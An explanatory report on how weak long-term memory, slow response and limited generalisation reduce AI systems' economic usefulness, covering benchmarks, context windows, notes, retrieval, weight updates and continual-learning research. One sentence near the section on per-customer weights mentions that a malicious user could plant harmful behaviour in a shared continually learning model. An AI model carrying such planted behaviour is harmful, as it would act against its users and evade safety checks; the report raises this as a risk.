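# Limits of AI systems' long-term memory, speed and generalisation as constraints on economic usefulness

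## What do memory, speed and generalisation mean for an AI system at work?

People use long-term memory, speed and generalisation in almost every job, but AI systems have been weaker in these abilities than in mathematics and examinations. This may help to explain why a system can prove a theorem that mathematicians had left open for decades and still fail at work that an office employee does without much thought. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, yet it scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, all solvable by people, in which the player has to discover the rules by playing.

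The proposed explanation is that AI systems keep little of what they learn at work, respond too slowly for some tasks, and transfer skills poorly between different kinds of task. Each of these limits may apply to some systems and not others.

### Basic terms

An AI *model* is a program that has learned from many examples how to produce an output, such as text, from an input. What it learned is stored in its *weights*, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, but they normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so nothing from one conversation is stored in them for the next. A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. This includes the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own working. Information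 can affect the answer only if it is in the weights or the context window.

An *agent* is a model set up to take a series of actions with software tools toward a goal. The *harness* is the software around the model that runs those actions and stores its notes, files and history. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the harness determines which tools the model can use and what carries over from one request to the next, so two systems using the same model can perform very differently. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A benchmark score belongs to the model and harness together, even when a headline gives only the model's name.

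### The three limits

Suppose an AI agent keeps the books for a small joinery. The owner forwards receipts and bank statements, and the agent enters them in an accounting program, sends invoices, answers suppliers' questions and prepares the accounts at the end of each month.

*Long-term memory* is the ability to keep and use what was learned in earlier sessions of work. Suppose a joinery's owner tells an AI agent in March that timber bought for a particular kitchen goes on that customer's job, while offcuts go to general stock. If the agent applies the rule in April without being reminded, it has long-term memory of the rule. General knowledge can't replace this memory, because an agent can have all of tax law in its weights and nothing about this joinery. A system might retain the rule through notes, a searchable archive or a change to its weights. *Continual learning* is the more demanding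 ability to get better at later tasks through experience of earlier ones, without losing older skills. A bookkeeper shows it by making fewer mistakes in the June accounts than in the March ones, having seen where the earlier mistakes came from.

The useful measure of speed is *response time*, the time between an event or request and the system's completed action. Suppose a supplier rings to ask whether the joinery has paid an invoice. The agent may write text far faster than any clerk but still keep the caller waiting, because it first produces a long stretch of reasoning and then has to click through four screens to find the payment. A phone call is also a *real-time task*, in which the situation keeps changing while the system decides what to do. The caller may ask a second question or hang up.

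*Generalisation* is success on tasks that differ from those a system was trained on. Suppose the joinery's accountant asks the agent to switch to an accounting program that wasn't in its training. Double-entry bookkeeping works as before, but the menus have different names and the steps come in a different order. A human bookkeeper would adapt after about a week. How well the agent copes depends on how much the new program differs from the ones in its training, so generalisation is a matter of degree.

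An agent can be strong in one of these and weak in another. It might answer the supplier within a second but get the answer wrong because it has lost what the owner said last week about a disputed delivery. It might have all the joinery's conventions in its notes and still fail to post an entry in the new program. Or it might master that program through twenty minutes of trial and error, which is too long for someone waiting on the phone.

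The abilities also affect one another, which makes failures hard to diagnose. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which requires it to choose which notes to carry forward through a game. The other harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. With it, the model scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. On the games that the model solved with both harnesses, it was also about 3.66 times faster in total with the second and used 49% fewer tokens. Much of what looked like poor generalisation was therefore caused by the loss of earlier reasoning, which also slowed the model down. However, the games are short, with fixed rules and closed goals,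 and the retained material covered only a single game, so the result does not show whether an agent would still apply a rule it had learned months earlier.

### How the limits reduce economic value

Some tasks cannot be given to the agent at all. If it cannot answer a caller within a few seconds, the joinery cannot have it answer the phone, however good its ledger is. The firm must still pay someone to stay at the desk all day, including the hours when the phone does not ring. Similarly, if the agent cannot use unfamiliar payroll software, a person must still do the payroll.

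Other tasks can still be done, but the results are less useful. An agent with no record of the owner's rule will put all the timber under general stock. The accounts balance and an examiner would approve each entry, but the owner can no longer see which kitchens made money, which was much of the reason for keeping careful books. Delay can also make a task less useful, as when an invoice reminder goes out after the customer has paid.

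Using the agent also takes people's time. *Briefing time* is the time a person needs to tell a system what an experienced worker would already know. The owner does most of this briefing once for a new employee, but has to repeat it every session for an agent that starts afresh, or else keep a set of written instructions up to date. The owner also has to check the work. Over the months, an employer learns where a particular bookkeeper tends to slip and looks there. An agent in unfamiliar software may make mistakes where nobody would think to look, so the owner has to check everything. If briefing and checking take longer than doing the books, the joinery has no reason to use the agent, even though the agent could make any single entry.

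### Scoring the abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores memory and speed separately from other mental abilities. The paper aims to give a testable definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The theory underlies almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

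They took ten broad abilities from this theory and gave each a weight of 10%, so a system scoring 100% would count as AGI. Each broad ability divides into narrower ones worth a few points each, with sample questions and, in some cases, a pass mark on an existing benchmark. The result specifies tasks that anyone can give to a system and grade by hand. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, and accept that other weightings would be reasonable. They applied the scheme to two OpenAI models.

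| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

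The total score more than doubled in about two years, with the largest gains in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but the scores for speed, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval did not change. Both models scored zero on storage, the ability to take in something new and still have it later, which is the kind of long-term memory a bookkeeper needs. The retrieval score measures how fluently a model produces ideas from stored knowledge and whether it avoids inventing facts.

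In the storage tests, an evaluator gives the system some information and then asks for it in a new session, typically after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, with external tools switched off. In one test, the system learns a procedure for cleaning a certain type of dataset (normalise one column, remove outliers from another, encode a third with a given dictionary) and must carry it out a week later when told to clean the data. Other tests require it to recall a phone number or the plot of a short story, or to use a person's preferred email sign-off without being prompted. One sample request, which the joinery's owner might make, is to format the balance sheet to match the new standard "discussed this week".

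The speed result is more mixed than a score of three out of ten suggests. There are ten speed tests worth one point each, and a system earns the point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, including any time it spends reasoning before it answers. Both models passed in reading, writing and simple arithmetic. Both scored zero for scanning and comparing material, for reaction time to one signal or to several, and for moving a mouse pointer, for example to close all the tabs in a browser window one by one. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a commentary that shares an author with the framework, reports that GPT-5 is much faster than people at text and mathematics but slower at certain tasks with sound, images or a computer screen. It adds that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length over questions that needed hardly any reasoning. At the joinery, such an agent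 would read a year of bank statements in moments but be slow to respond to the supplier.

The row closest to generalisation is on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as solving problems that learned habits alone cannot solve. GPT-5 earned seven points here, but none for adaptation, the test most like a change of accounting software. In that test, the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone, then drop it when the rule changes without warning. Some of the missing points may reflect difficulty interpreting images more than poor reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that on Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzle as a written description instead of an image. An agent that fails in a new program might likewise understand the bookkeeping but misread the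 screen.

### The dispute over outside tools

The memory test can be criticised for forbidding notes, since human bookkeepers consult files rather than rely on recall alone. An agent that wrote the timber rule in its notes in March and read it again in April would do the owner's work correctly but still score zero. It is also hard to distinguish consistently between an ability and an aid. The GPT-5 scores come from its "Auto" mode, in which the model could write out its reasoning before answering, and this also uses skill with text to make up for a weakness elsewhere.

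Hendrycks and colleagues answer that such workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", hide a real weakness. They discuss two that stand in for memory. The first puts everything into a very long context window, which they consider expensive, liable to overload the model's attention, and unworkable for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. The second has the system search a store of documents and add what it finds to the window. They argue that this retrieves facts but doesn't give the system a memory of its own experience that it can keep updating. They suggest that a real solution might be an add-on module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

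On economic usefulness, the complaint seems right about the score. A firm pays for the whole system, including the harness, and a test of the bare model can only show what the harness has to supply. But the reply identifies the source of the expense, which is that someone or something has to decide what to write down, find the right note when it is needed, and delete it when the owner changes the rule. Notes work well for explicit instructions, but it is harder to write down a sense of which customers pay late because they are short of money and which because they are disorganised. Finding out how much of the gap good notes can close will take experiments on actual tasks. The framework was never meant to settle this, and by its own account its measurement does not directly predict automation.

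They also caution that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They compare a system to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest components. That seems too strong for paid work, where the importance of a weakness depends on the job. A system could keep the joinery's ledger without any musical ability, but it would do badly over a month without memory.

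### Later scores

The table describes models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026 the framework's website, which Hendrycks and colleagues maintain, still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still took its figures for a frontier model from the same table. Nobody appears to have repeated the memory storage measurement on the same terms, so the score of zero doesn't establish how current systems perform. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps but thought memory would need one breakthrough. Khoja gave even odds of a total score above 95% by the end of 2028.

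Scores of this kind can go out of date within months. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% even with the standard harness. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers had proposed and found that none was generally accepted. Astra had no direct results on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

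Google DeepMind had proposed its own list of abilities six months earlier. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in March in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public contest to build the tests it requires. The full framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), lists ten faculties and hypothesises that a system with a serious weakness in any of them would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. It separates memory, which is storing and retrieving information over time, from learning, which is gaining new knowledge or skill through experience, study or instruction. The distinction matters for the joinery because an agent could retrieve every instruction the owner gave it in March and still be no better at keeping the books in June.

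## How does an AI system keep what it learns after a task ends?

By default, an agent loses what it learned when a session ends, as Anthropic points out in *Agents that remember* (2026), a notice for a developers' workshop. It keeps only what the harness saved or a developer trained into the model.

There are several ways to prevent the loss, and one formula covers them all. The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional work, writes a single step of learning as

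(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness stores outside them, and e for new experience, including any feedback. U is the procedure that turns experience into a change in θ or s, and n counts the updates. If the weights are frozen, the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), and anything the system learns has to be stored in s. At the joinery, the owner's correction about offcuts is part of e. Adding a line to the agent's notes changes s, while retraining the model on the corrected ledger changes θ.

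In-context learning alone changes neither the model's weights nor any external memory. An agent follows a correction for the rest of the session because the correction is still in its context window, but nothing carries over to the next session.

### A longer context window

The simplest way for an AI system to keep what it learns is never to end the session. The whole history stays in the context window word for word, so nobody has to decide in advance what will matter. The main obstacle is the amount of computer memory this requires.

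For each token in the window, each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys to find the relevant earlier ones, then draws on their values. It stores them because recomputing them for every new token would be far slower. Most models do this in several parallel *heads*, so

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

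The 2 counts the key and the value, and the head size is the number of entries in each.

Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November 2026, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists 24 distinct layers. The middle 12 run three times, so each token makes 48 layer passes. The model has eight key-value heads, and each number takes two bytes. The listed total of 192 KiB per token implies a head size of 128:

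2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes

At that rate, a full window of 1,048,576 tokens would need 206 GB, about four times as much as the model's 26.4 billion weights. The design avoids most of this because five layers in every six use only the latest 1,024 tokens and can discard anything older. Only eight of the 48 passes have to keep the whole history, so each additional token needs about 33 KB.

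The text an employee handles in a year exceeds the context window. Suppose, for illustration, that an office worker reads and writes 20,000 words on each of 225 working days. That makes 4.5 million words, or about 6 million tokens at the usual rate of four tokens to three words. A company's files contain even more text. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's memory research, describes a test with 350,000 internal documents totalling about 420 million tokens.

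| Material | Tokens | If every layer kept everything | With Inkling 2 Mini's short-range layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 197 KB | 33 KB |
| Full window | 1.05 million | 206 GB | 34.5 GB |
| One worker's year | 6 million | 1.2 TB | 197 GB |
| Company documents | 420 million | 83 TB | 14 TB |

As plain text, the worker's year takes up about 27 MB. The keys and values are about 7,000 times larger, even in the memory-saving design, and must stay in fast memory while the model works. The year is also nearly six times longer than the model's context window, so it would not fit.

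Inkling 2 Mini shares each set of keys and values among three of its 24 query heads, which cuts the store to a third. Other designs shrink it further. *Latent attention*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses keys and values before storing them. It slightly outperformed ordinary attention in DeepSeek's own comparison, according to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*. The large open-weight model Kimi K3 combines latent attention with Kimi Delta Attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). Delta attention keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token, so its memory use does not grow with the text.

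A fixed-size summary has to lose some information. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models could find a number hidden in a long text. RWKV-7, which keeps a fixed-size summary, succeeded 93.8% of the time at 4,000 tokens but only 12.6% at 16,000. A model with ordinary attention fell from 100% to 94.2% over the same range. A loss like RWKV-7's is serious for a bookkeeper, who often needs one exact figure from months ago.

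A long window also doesn't guarantee that the model uses it well. The same paper found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, both now old, failed at around 128,000 to 256,000 tokens in a test that scatters facts through a long text.

### Compressing the history into a summary

*Compaction* replaces the older part of a session with a summary written by the model when the context window fills up. The work then continues in a fresh window. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's methods, describes a version in which the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. It advises developers to make sure the summary captures everything relevant before they trim it. A lighter form of compaction removes only raw tool output that the agent has finished with, such as the full text of a bank statement after the agent has posted the entries.

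Compaction requires the model to reread the history and write a summary, but every later step then takes less compute because the context is shorter. The context loses whatever the summary leaves out. The joinery's agent might reduce a week's work to "all supplier invoices posted" and then be unable to explain why it charged one of them to general stock. It can look up the reason only if the harness has kept the full transcript. Each further round of compaction summarises an earlier summary, so small omissions can add up.

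GPT-6 Astra's summaries evidently kept most of what mattered in the short ARC-AGI-3 games, but doing the same over months of work is harder. Compaction also mainly prolongs a single session. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of Anthropic's research by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic does not count compaction as agent memory, a term it reserves for knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps between sessions.

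### Notes and skill files

An agent can also write notes to files that the harness makes available in later sessions. A note might record the owner's timber rule. A *skill file* records a procedure, such as the steps for exporting a month's transactions from the accounting program, so the agent does not have to work them out again.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains how this produces an agent that seems to work continuously. The agent is idle most of the time. An event, such as a scheduled task, starts a run; the agent does the work, saves a record of what happened, and goes idle again. An agent that has kept the joinery's books for a year has worked in hundreds of short sessions, linked by the records it saved.

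Storing notes costs almost nothing, but having the model read them costs money. Documentation from Cloudflare, which sells tools for building agents, gives the example of a block of important facts limited to 1,100 tokens. The agent sees this block on every turn, and larger collections go into a searchable store. A limit can also help the model follow its instructions. According to 杨, Anthropic found that Claude did this less well when it loaded too many notes at the start of a session.

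Knowing what to write is harder. During a session, the agent cannot tell which details will matter later, and it may write down something false. When Claude played *Pokémon Red* in one of Anthropic's tests, it noted the wrong position for a building, then relied on the note and fell into the same trap repeatedly. Without the note, it would at least have looked around again.

Anthropic's remedy is a process it calls *dreaming*, in which a model reviews a set of notes and the records of past sessions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that the company announced it on 6 May 2026 for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for running agents. A developer submits the notes and records, and can add instructions, such as to concentrate on coding style and ignore notes about one-off bugs. Anthropic's documentation shows that the service counts the tokens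 each job uses, so the review adds a running cost to that of the original work.

Dreaming lets a system revise its notes with hindsight. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents it as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. In the *Pokémon* case, the process compared the note with the record of play, found the error and rewrote the note. It can also link related notes and move the most useful ones into the text that every session loads. At the joinery, it might find that the owner had corrected the same entry four times and write a rule that was not obvious from any single session.

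Notes can keep only what text can express, but that includes procedures, lists of exceptions and worked examples. *Continual Learning Exam* places current agent products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex near the bottom of a five-tier scale of learning ability. Predefined procedures govern their memory and skills, although the agents have begun to choose what to keep and reuse.

### Retrieval from a store

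*Retrieval* stores the full material outside the window and fetches only the parts that seem relevant to a request. In a common version, the harness splits documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same to the request, finds the passages whose lists are most similar, and adds their text to the window. Other systems search by keyword, or let the agent open and search the files itself.

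According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, researchers at Meta introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020. It is the best-known way to give an AI system memory through a separate database, and the article says that Claude's ability to recall facts about a user also relies on one.

The store keeps everything saved to it and can be far larger than any context window. The 420 million tokens of company documents would fill Inkling 2 Mini's window four hundred times but fit easily on an ordinary disk. However, the agent can't use what its search fails to find. If the joinery's owner asks where to charge some walnut, a search for "walnut" may miss a rule that mentions only "timber bought for a particular kitchen". A search can also return an old rule alongside the one that replaced it, with nothing to show which is current. If the answer depends on a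 pattern across two hundred invoices, no single passage contains it.

An organised summary can help when information is scattered. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a test in which Claude used both search and a wiki, a set of linked pages arranged by topic. The wiki helped on questions about company documents but gave no clear benefit on a task where one document usually held the answer. Building and updating the wiki took extra computation. A firm that mostly looks up single invoices would have little reason to pay for a wiki.

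### Changes to the weights

Notes, summaries and retrieved passages give the model text to read, which takes up space in its context window. Changing the model's weights affects its behaviour without using that space, and can capture habits that nobody has put into words. But the new knowledge is spread across many weights, so a developer cannot easily inspect it or delete a single rule when that rule changes.

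*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original table of weights, W, and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W to give W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

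These small add-ons, or *adapters*, are already available commercially. Transformer notes that Google's Vertex AI service lets customers adapt Gemini models with LoRA, and that an adapter takes only about as much memory as a short phone video. It adds that adapters suit small updates but cannot handle larger changes in skill. An adapter might teach a model how the joinery describes its jobs, but it is a poor way to teach a new trade.

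*Test-time training* adjusts a model during use, with a training goal built from the material it is processing. Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that such training contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps useful changes for later sessions. Changes discarded when a session ends last no longer than in-context learning.

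### Catastrophic forgetting

A network trained on new material may lose what it learned before, a problem researchers call *catastrophic interference* or *catastrophic forgetting*. *Continual Learning Exam* traces the finding to 1989 research showing that when networks learned things in sequence, later updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge.

The cause is easy to see in the mathematics. Let L_new be the error on the new material and L_old the error on the old. Each training step moves the weights a short distance η in the direction that reduces L_new. For a small step, the effect on the old error is approximately

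change in L_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The symbol ∇L stands for the direction in which an error rises fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, the product in brackets is positive and the old error falls too, but if they conflict, the old error rises. Training does not use L_old, so nothing corrects the damage. A model trained for weeks on the joinery's ledger could get worse at drafting letters, and nobody would notice until the owner next asked for one.

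The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples in with the new so that L_old is part of the training again. Developers must keep suitable old data and pay to train on it repeatedly. *Regularisation* estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and penalises changes to them. *Distillation* trains the updated model to reproduce the old model's answers. Other methods, including adapters, add new weights for new knowledge and leave the old ones unchanged. Each method requires more computation, makes the model larger or limits what it can learn.

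### Nested learning and sleep

Two related designs from Google attempt a more general solution. Behrouz and colleagues observe that an ordinary language model has memory at two extreme speeds. Its attention changes with every token and retains nothing after the context ends, while the layers that hold its long-term knowledge never change after training. *Nested learning* adds blocks that update at rates between these extremes, so that the faster blocks can adapt to new information while the slower ones retain what the model learned earlier. For example, if one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, the first updates ten times as often.

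The researchers built a model of this type, called Hope, and tested it on several tasks. In one, versions based on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights had to sort text into categories that arrived a few at a time, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. Hope was more accurate than in-context learning and two established continual-learning methods on all three datasets. In another test, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from its training. In-context learning did well on each language alone, but translation quality collapsed when the model learned them in sequence. With three extra levels of memory, Hope did almost as well in sequence as in-context learning had on single languages. The models the team trained from scratch for general language tests were smaller, with 760 million and 1.3 billion weights.

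The researchers write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They regard it as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size must drop something to make room. "They're probably just making the model forget a little bit less," Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer. He added that people still have to supply the model with neatly prepared data. That requirement matters for office work, where data arrive in forms such as half-finished emails and spoken corrections.

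Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, added a second phase in which the model stops taking in new material. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience in October 2026. The aim is to move knowledge out of a fast block before the next update overwrites it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The system works out the fast block's next update but does not apply it yet.
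2. It makes a "student" version of the model that includes this update and a small set of fresh weights in the slower block.
3. It trains only the fresh weights, until the student behaves like the model did before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears old add-on weights from the fast block, which frees that space for new material.

The system then enters a phase that the researchers, like Anthropic, call dreaming. Anthropic's version rewrites notes. In Google's version, the model writes practice text about the new material, trains separate copies of itself on promising pieces, and learns to produce the kinds of text that improve its performance.

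In the main test of factual learning, the model studied passages from Wikipedia and then answered questions about them without seeing the passages again.

| Method | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier self-training method | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, best version | 48.9% | 46.2% |

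The gain from sleep is large compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model almost nothing it could use. Most of that gain comes from dreaming, as accuracy falls to around 36% without it. But the improvement over SEAL is only two or three points, and the model still answered more than half of the questions wrongly. A joinery could not rely on this method for invoice numbers, which a searchable file would return exactly.

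The other results are on a similar scale. Sleep raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 73.8% to 79.2%. It also reached 80% success on visual puzzles with a 1-billion-weight model, but there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had first removed tasks that were unsolvable under standard settings. None of the tests resembled months of paid work. Each sleep also needs new weights. The researchers suggest including spare weights at the start and activating them gradually, which delays reaching the capacity limit but doesn't remove it.

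### Continual backpropagation

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the founders of the AI company Oak Lab, he says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called *continual backpropagation*. Dohare and colleagues described the algorithm in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023).

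That work addressed a different problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which an ordinary network trained on many tasks in a row gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. In one experiment, a network learned to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another, and its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation prevents this by regularly resetting a small fraction of the units that contribute least, so some of the network is always fresh.

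The experiments tested networks far smaller than a modern language model on image classification and simulated control tasks. They are good evidence that a network can keep learning new tasks, but this does not guarantee that it will remember old ones, and a bookkeeper needs to remember the first task after the 2,000th. Sutton's claim about forgetting is therefore a prediction about where these ideas will lead. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that learns continuously on 20 watts of power.

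### The cost of separate weights for each customer

Even with a perfect method for updating weights, running the updated models would still be a problem. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights from memory, and for a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. Providers therefore process many sequences of text at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

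A rough formula gives the number needed. Suppose a model has N weights of b bytes each and uses A of them for any one token. If the processor reads M bytes and performs C operations per second, reading all the weights takes Nb/M seconds, and the arithmetic for S sequences takes about 2AS/C. The two times are equal when

S = (C/M) × (b/2) × (N/A)

With fewer sequences, the processor is idle part of the time. Many large models are *sparse*, meaning they use only a small share of their weights for each token. This makes N/A high, which raises the number of sequences needed.

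Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a sparse model such as DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences, all using the same weights, to run efficiently. A large company whose staff and agents generate that much traffic could run its own constantly updated version at a reasonable cost. A single user with a private version might get less than a hundredth of the normal output from the same computing power. The joinery's agent, which usually works on one thing at a time, is close to the single-user case. Storing separate versions of even a small model like Inkling 2 Mini for a thousand firms would also take about 53 TB.

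These figures apply when each customer needs a full set of changed weights. Patel makes an exception for low-rank adapters, since thousands of customers can share the main model while each adds only a small set of numbers. The price of customising weights for each customer therefore depends on how much job knowledge an adapter can store. If it can store most of what a bookkeeper learns in a year, a small firm could afford one. Otherwise, small firms would have to rely on notes and retrieval while large ones paid for models that learn.

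A provider could instead train one shared model on all its customers' sessions, which would spread the cost. But the model would then mix the joinery's habits with those of every other firm, and some firms would refuse to share their records. Patel also warns that a malicious user might plant harmful behaviour in a model that learns from everyone. The provider would have to keep repeating its safety checks, because results for one version of the weights may not hold for a later one.

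## Do AI systems get better at a job with experience?

An AI system can remember what its employer tells it without getting better at the work. The joinery's agent could recall every correction and still not notice that one of them applies to a new invoice. It has improved only if its work in March lets it do the April accounts faster or with fewer mistakes.

Employers mostly want AI systems to improve with experience, but most tests of AI memory measure recall. In these tests, a system answers questions about a long history of conversations. The benchmark *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) measures improvement directly.

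A test of whether AI systems learn from experience needs tasks that share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a database or the habits of an opponent. The system must not know this structure from training, and it needs feedback, such as error messages, from which to work it out. Running an ordinary benchmark's questions one after another would not test this kind of learning, because the questions are unrelated. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition in which solving the first problem does little to help with the second. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks in Continual Learning Bench were realistic and that experience ought to help with them.

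The benchmark has 301 items in six sequences, which cover software repair, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database questions, poker and sales forecasting.

### Measuring the gain from experience

A high score does not show that a system has learned anything, since a strong model might do well on every item from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice. In one run it keeps whatever it can from earlier items, and in the other the researchers reset it before every item. The *gain* on item t is the difference between the two scores:

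gₜ = rₜ(with history) − rₜ(reset)

If an item is unusually hard, it is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

The six tasks have different units. Poker scores are profits, for example, while database scores depend on the number of queries. To combine them, the researchers divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

normalised gain = (R(with history) − R(reset)) / (R(max) − R(reset))

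R is the average score per item and R(max) is the highest average possible. A result of 0% means that experience made no difference, and a negative result means that it lowered the average score. A result of 100% would mean that experience raised it to R(max).

### Learning an unfamiliar database

The database task resembles the first weeks of a data engineer's job. An agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews, and nobody tells it how the data are organised. It can run up to 15 trial queries before answering each question. A correct answer scores

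r = 1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer scores zero.

The researchers gave the database problems that real ones often have. Table and column names are cryptic abbreviations. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for office products and musical instruments are in dollars. Some columns look useful but contain old or incomplete data.

One early question is how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent that has already found the right table and column can answer after one query, which scores 0.93. If the reset agent needs three queries, it scores 0.80, and the gain is 0.13. If it answers wrongly, it scores zero, and the gain is 0.93. Avoiding a wrong answer therefore adds far more to the gain than saving a few queries. Much of the gain on this task came from the reset agent's frequent zeros, and less came from steady improvement by the agent that kept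 its history.

After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a new price column for electronics but keep the old one, split the dates of some reviews into separate years and months, and replace one table while keeping the old version under a new name. According to Snorkel AI's transcript, they tell the agent that the database has been migrated. The agent still has to work out which of its earlier discoveries remain true.

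Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best on this task. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without it, so its normalised gain was

(0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 43.6%

No agent can achieve a gain of 100% here, because that would require answering every question correctly without running any queries. An agent with the same starting point that needed one query per question would achieve a gain of about 92%.

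### How much the systems learned

Across all six tasks, the highest normalised gain was 25.4%, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved with the simplest method, keeping the whole history in the context window. The table breaks this figure down by task, using Asawa and colleagues' totals.

| Task | Items | What earlier items can teach | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts for a furniture retailer | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 71% |
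| Questions about a database | 40 | Where the data are and how each table records them | 25% |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Fixing bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the main code is and which tests to run | 23% |
| Survival estimates for a fictional disease | 20 | Risk factors that each study records differently | 7% |
| Poker against opponents with fixed habits | 120 | How each opponent bets | 3% |

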